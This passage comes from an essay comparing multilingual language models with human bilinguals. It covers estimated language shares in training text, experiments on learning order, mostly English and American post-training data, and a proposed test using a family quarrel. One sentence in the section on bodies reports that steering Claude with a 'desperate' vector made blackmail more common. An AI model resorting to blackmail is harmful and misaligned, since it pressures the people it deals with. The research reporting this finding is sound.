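The closest counterpart to frequency of use is a language's share of the training text. Companies seldom publish it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases and found only two that adequately disclosed the mix of languages. The available figures are lopsided. According to *Beyond English* (2025), English made up 92.6 percent of GPT-3's training text and Korean 0.017 percent. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that multilingual text, spread over 17 languages, made up about 7 percent of the pretraining mixture for a much newer open model. French and Arabic account for about two-thirds of the multilingual text prepared for that model.

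Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the shares for models whose developers had not disclosed them. They had each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and counted the languages. These are some of the estimated percentages, with those for Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for comparison:

| Text | English | Chinese | Japanese | German |
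|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Sarashina2.2 (Japanese) | 73.7 | 2.0 | 21.3 | 0.3 |

The method put Llama 2's languages in roughly the order its developers reported, which supports the rankings more than the exact percentages. If the estimates are about right, English dominates the training text of even the Chinese and Japanese models. A long list of supported languages can also mislead. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) notes that Qwen3's developers report 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, but by this estimate 117 of those languages together make up less than 4 percent of the text.

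Proficiency also has a counterpart, since researchers can test how well a model performs in each language. Proficiency usually rises with exposure. A small Llama 3.1 model solved 79 percent of a set of school maths problems in English and 53 percent in Japanese. But Gemma 3 solved 84 percent in Swahili and 76 percent in Japanese, although Swahili is much rarer on the web. Such exceptions can help separate the effects of proficiency and exposure. Gemma's emotional responses should be stronger in Swahili if they depend on proficiency, but probably stronger in Japanese if they depend on exposure.

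Frequency of use has only a partial counterpart in a model, however. A person's Korean changes as they speak it, but a trained model's weights stay fixed while people talk to it. Even a million conversations in Korean won't change its Korean unless the developer later trains it on them.

### Early learning

Developers usually mix languages from the start of pretraining. In this respect, a model is more like a child who hears a lot of English and a little of many other languages from birth than like someone who starts English at school.

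Even when a model learns one language after another, the order doesn't have the effect it has in people. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues trained small models on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens of each language. Some models were trained on both languages from the beginning, while others started English only after finishing the other language. People tend to do better with an early start, but the models that started English late did as well as the others or slightly better.

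When training on text in their first language stopped, the models quickly lost that language, much like Korean children adopted by French families and brought up without Korean. Adults who emigrate seldom lose their first language. Constantinescu and colleagues produced a more human pattern by penalising changes to the parameters that had mattered most for the first language. The models then kept more of that language and learned English less well. So if a first language is more emotional because the brain becomes less adaptable after childhood, ordinary training has no counterpart to that cause, although a developer could add one.

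Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, examined a tiny model trained in a similar way and found that the penalty hardly changed how its later layers represented sentences. They ran each condition only once, with 20 test sentences per language, so the result is weak evidence about whether the penalty works.

Some commercially useful models get extra training in a language after their main training is finished. *Jais 3* (2026) describes Arabic models built by further training finished K2-Horizon models, which raised their average scores in Arabic by 9 to 35 points. The K2-Horizon models had already been trained on Arabic, the second-largest language in their multilingual text after French, so the extra training improved their Arabic rather than teaching them a new language late.

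Takase and Honda's results for Japanese also suggest that the amount of text matters more than the timing. Extra Japanese training raised Llama 3.1's score on one set of questions about Japan from 31 to 58 percent. Across the models they compared, scores on Japanese culture rose with the total computation used to train on Japanese, whether that training came at the beginning or was added later. The trend was loose, and the models differed in many other ways. The results also concern factual knowledge, so testing whether timing affects emotional responses would still require training two models on the same text in different orders.

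### Bodies and emotional contexts

Pavlenko distinguishes between recognising that a word is unpleasant and reacting to it with the body. A model has no skin, pupils or amygdala, so it seems capable only of recognition. In her terms, all its languages would be disembodied, including English.

Some internal states in a model arguably have part of the effect of a bodily reaction. Adding the "desperate" vector to Claude made blackmail more common, much as panic can change what a person does. But the human finding depends on two processes, where one can change without the other, and a model would need something similar. The emotion vectors at the end of a user's message and those just before the reply are possible candidates, since they differ. If activity at the end of the message were equal in English and Korean but activity before the reply were weaker in Korean, that would be a reasonable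 counterpart to what Eilola and Havelka saw in people.

The emotional context of learning has a closer counterpart in a model. According to Caldwell-Harris, explanations of this kind are the most common, and they rest on the associative nature of human memory. Caldwell-Harris also describes how learners work out from many examples which parts of a situation most often accompany a phrase, which is close to what happens in pretraining. In English novels, "Go to your room" tends to appear near slammed doors and tears, and a model has to learn that association to predict the next words well.

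In another language, the same phrase may have appeared in less emotional text. K2-Horizon's training text in nine languages includes question-and-answer pairs that software generated from English web pages and then translated. Such text probably contains few family arguments. If emotional context is the cause, training on a thousand Swahili family letters should strengthen a model's emotional responses in Swahili more than training on the same amount of text from Swahili engineering manuals. If exposure is the cause, the manuals should work equally well. This comparison would be a version of the test that Caldwell-Harris's theory needs, with a model in place of the Dutch engineer who works in English all day.

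Reading a phrase in an emotional scene is still different from being part of the scene. *Social acquisition context matters* reports that American speakers of English had stronger brain responses to American taboo words than to British ones. All the words were in their first language, so the result points to social experience with them. A model has only the written record of other people's experiences. When a parent in a text says "Go to your room", the model learns to predict both the parent's words and the child's, but it isn't the child who has to go.

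### Culture and translated conversations

Taking part in a culture includes being corrected by other people, as when a Korean child fails to greet a grandmother properly. Pretraining can give a model descriptions of such corrections, and more text provides more of them. On the same questions about Japan, Sarashina2.2, a small Japanese model, got 52 percent right, while a Qwen model about ten times its size but trained on far less Japanese got 27 percent.

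The closest counterpart to correction is post-training, in which developers reward some answers and discourage others. Much of its data comes from English. *Pragyaan* (2025) describes open post-training datasets as predominantly English. K2-Horizon's developers removed everything not in English from one source of instructions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that linguists and native speakers wrote 2.4 percent of the multilingual examples Meta used to train Llama 3 as an assistant, while translated reasoning problems made up 34.6 percent.

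Training on translated English data can improve a model's command of a language, but it is less likely to teach the model how Koreans, for example, handle a quarrel. In *Multi-SFT* (2026), seven of nine models did better on multilingual tests when trained on a multilingual version of some English datasets than when trained on the originals. The English in post-training datasets is also mostly American. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) counted words with different American and British forms in 21 of these datasets, and 76 percent were American. In data about which answers are safe, 87 percent were American.

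Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to estimate how much training material refers to a particular culture. They found such references in 65 percent of a sample of multilingual web pages, 12 percent of instructions, 18 percent of the prompts in a set of preference data and less than 1 percent of reasoning problems. Maths and code explain part of the drop, but it also appeared within the humanities and arts, from 88 percent of web pages to 49 percent of instructions. The real drop may be smaller, because the labels covered whole web pages but only the users' side of conversations, and a long page has more room to mention a festival or a president than a one-line question does.

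### The case for the comparison

Supporters of the comparison need only some of the causes to match. They can point to unequal exposure, since a person may have met one language far more often than the others and in a wider range of situations, and a model's training text can have the same imbalance. They can also point to a shared store of concepts. Benymon and colleagues cite Grosjean's view that a bilingual is not two monolinguals in one person, and a model likewise uses the same parameters for all its languages. Its emotion vectors often work across languages, but the words around "shame" in Korean text may still link the shared concept to different situations than the words around it in English text do.

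Models also fall back on their stronger languages, as bilinguals do. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that prompts in most languages led models to reason mainly in English, and likened some of this language mixing to a bilingual's switch to the stronger language when the weaker one fails. The comparison has limits, because prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai tended to produce a mixture with Chinese. Which language works best also depends on the model's training, so a language can be foreign to one model and not to another, as it can with people. In Takase and Honda's tests, Llama 3.1 solved more maths problems when reasoning in English than in Japanese, while the Japanese model LLM-jp did better in Japanese.

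The language in use also affects the result. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that when a sentence mixes two languages, a model's internal activity leans towards one of them, depending on both the grammar and the words. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that after models' answers in several languages were translated into English, another model could still match most of them to the culture of the original language. A mention of rupees or a local ministry would be enough to make the match, so the finding is better evidence of language-specific associations than of a second emotion repertoire.

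### The case against it

The most obvious objection is that a first language gets its emotional force from having a body and a childhood, and a model has neither. Supporters can reply that childhood may not be essential, since some people find a later language more emotional than their first after years with a partner who speaks it. Opponents can answer that these people still have bodies, and that the later language becomes attached to feelings they already have.

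Another objection is that a Korean-English bilingual has one set of memories, which they can recall in either language, while a model's Korean and English text comes mostly from different authors. A difference between the model's languages may therefore just be a difference between two groups of people. Text in one language can also cover several countries. Among the culturally marked Spanish web pages that Sahu and colleagues could connect with a place, 32 percent concerned Spain, 13 percent Mexico and 13 percent Argentina, a mix that doesn't match any one bilingual's experience. Supporters of the comparison can reply that post-training gives the model a single character who answers in every language, and that this character should be compared with a person. But if developers form the character mainly with English examples, little of that training is in Korean.

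The hardest objection to answer is that the comparison may be unnecessary. If the only matching causes are the amount and kind of text, we can predict weaker performance in Swahili without comparing models to bilinguals. The comparison is useful only if it predicts something that a shortage of text does not. It makes at least one such prediction, which is that emotional responses will be weaker even in a language the model understands equally well, and that the gap will be widest for the kind of phrases people hear at home. A general shortage of text should affect "Go to your room" no more than an equally common phrase from an office.

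### A family quarrel in two languages

A multilingual model could also be compared with other things, and an invented example shows where they differ. Someone writes: "On Sunday my brother shouted at our father about money. Dad left the table and hasn't spoken to us since. I just sat there." Suppose most Americans say that in the writer's place they would mainly feel anger at the brother, and most Koreans say guilt towards the father. Researchers send the model the message in English and in Korean and ask how it would feel in the writer's place. Its answer in English is anger.

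| If the model resembles | Its answer in Korean | What should change that answer |
|---|---|---|
| A late bilingual dominant in English | Anger, with a weaker internal response | More emotional Korean text in training |
| A translator | Anger, equally strong | A Korean word with no close English match |
| An actor | Anger, or guilt if the Korean suggests a Korean role | Telling it whom to play |
| A population of monolingual writers | Mostly guilt, sometimes anger | Different authors for the Korean text |

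The late bilingual here has learned Korean without living among Koreans. One with Korean friends and in-laws might also name guilt, so finding guilt would not rule out every kind of bilingual. The weaker emotional response is the more distinctive prediction, but researchers have yet to test it properly. In tests of the related effect on moral choices, the models did not become more willing to accept harm in their weaker languages.

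If a model answers like a translator, working out the answer in one form and then putting it into Korean, its answer to a question in Korean should match a translation of its English answer. Researchers could test this by having the model produce both. English emotion vectors also work in other languages, which fits this account, but the results on advice fit it less well. Won and Hu's models recommended confrontation less often in Korean, Japanese and Chinese than in German or Dutch. A good translator wouldn't change the advice, though odd wording in the translated questions could have changed it.

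If a model works like an actor, its answer should depend on the role it is given. The instruction "You are an American who speaks fluent Korean" should bring back anger even when the message is in Korean, and a Korean role should produce guilt even when the message is in English. The strong effect of naming a culture supports the comparison with an actor, but researchers have to change the role and the language separately. *From Monolingual to Bilingual* (2025) gave models their instructions in Dutch or Chinese when they were to act as monolingual speakers of that language, and in English when they were to act as bilinguals. Any difference between the monolingual and bilingual conditions could therefore come from the role or from the language of the instructions.

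If a model resembles a population of writers, its repeated answers should vary about as much as Koreans' answers do, with some blaming the brother and a few the father. The finished models in the earlier experiments often varied far less, as ERNIE did when it rated calm states. An English instruction to answer as a Korean should also produce what people who write in English think Koreans feel. That would explain the Dutch person with the windmills and the Russian who says "Comrade". But writers who each know only one language could not pass on what they had learned to writers in another, whereas a vector from Spanish examples helped a model recognise emotions in English.

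Testing the same model before and after post-training would help separate these last two comparisons. If its answers in Korean were varied but mostly guilt before post-training, and nearly always anger afterwards, the comparison to a population of writers would fit what the model learned from text, and the comparison to an actor playing an American would fit the assistant that people talk to.

### Representations, behaviour and feeling

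Even if the late bilingual turned out to be the best comparison, and the fear and anger vectors were half as active in Korean as in English, this would not show that the model feels anything in English. Researchers can use skin conductance to compare how strongly two languages move a person because nobody doubts that the person has feelings. It is uncertain whether a model has any, and its vectors could be more active in English even if it felt nothing in either language.

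Theories of emotion disagree about what more a model would need to have emotions. On the constructionist view, which Caldwell-Harris favours, bodily states are among the ingredients of an emotion. A model has information about the quarrel and something like a concept of anger, but no bodily state. Someone who accepts this view may conclude that the model has no emotions, though someone who thinks another kind of internal state could replace a bodily state may disagree. The results about English and Korean can't settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept all of them.

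Asking the model wouldn't help either. Its training text probably includes many accounts by people who say that a later language feels distant, and a model could learn to produce similar accounts of its Korean whether or not anything feels distant to it. Equal responses in English and Korean wouldn't show whether models have feelings. They would be compatible with having no feelings in either language, but also with strong feelings in both, since people who grow up with two languages can be moved equally by each.
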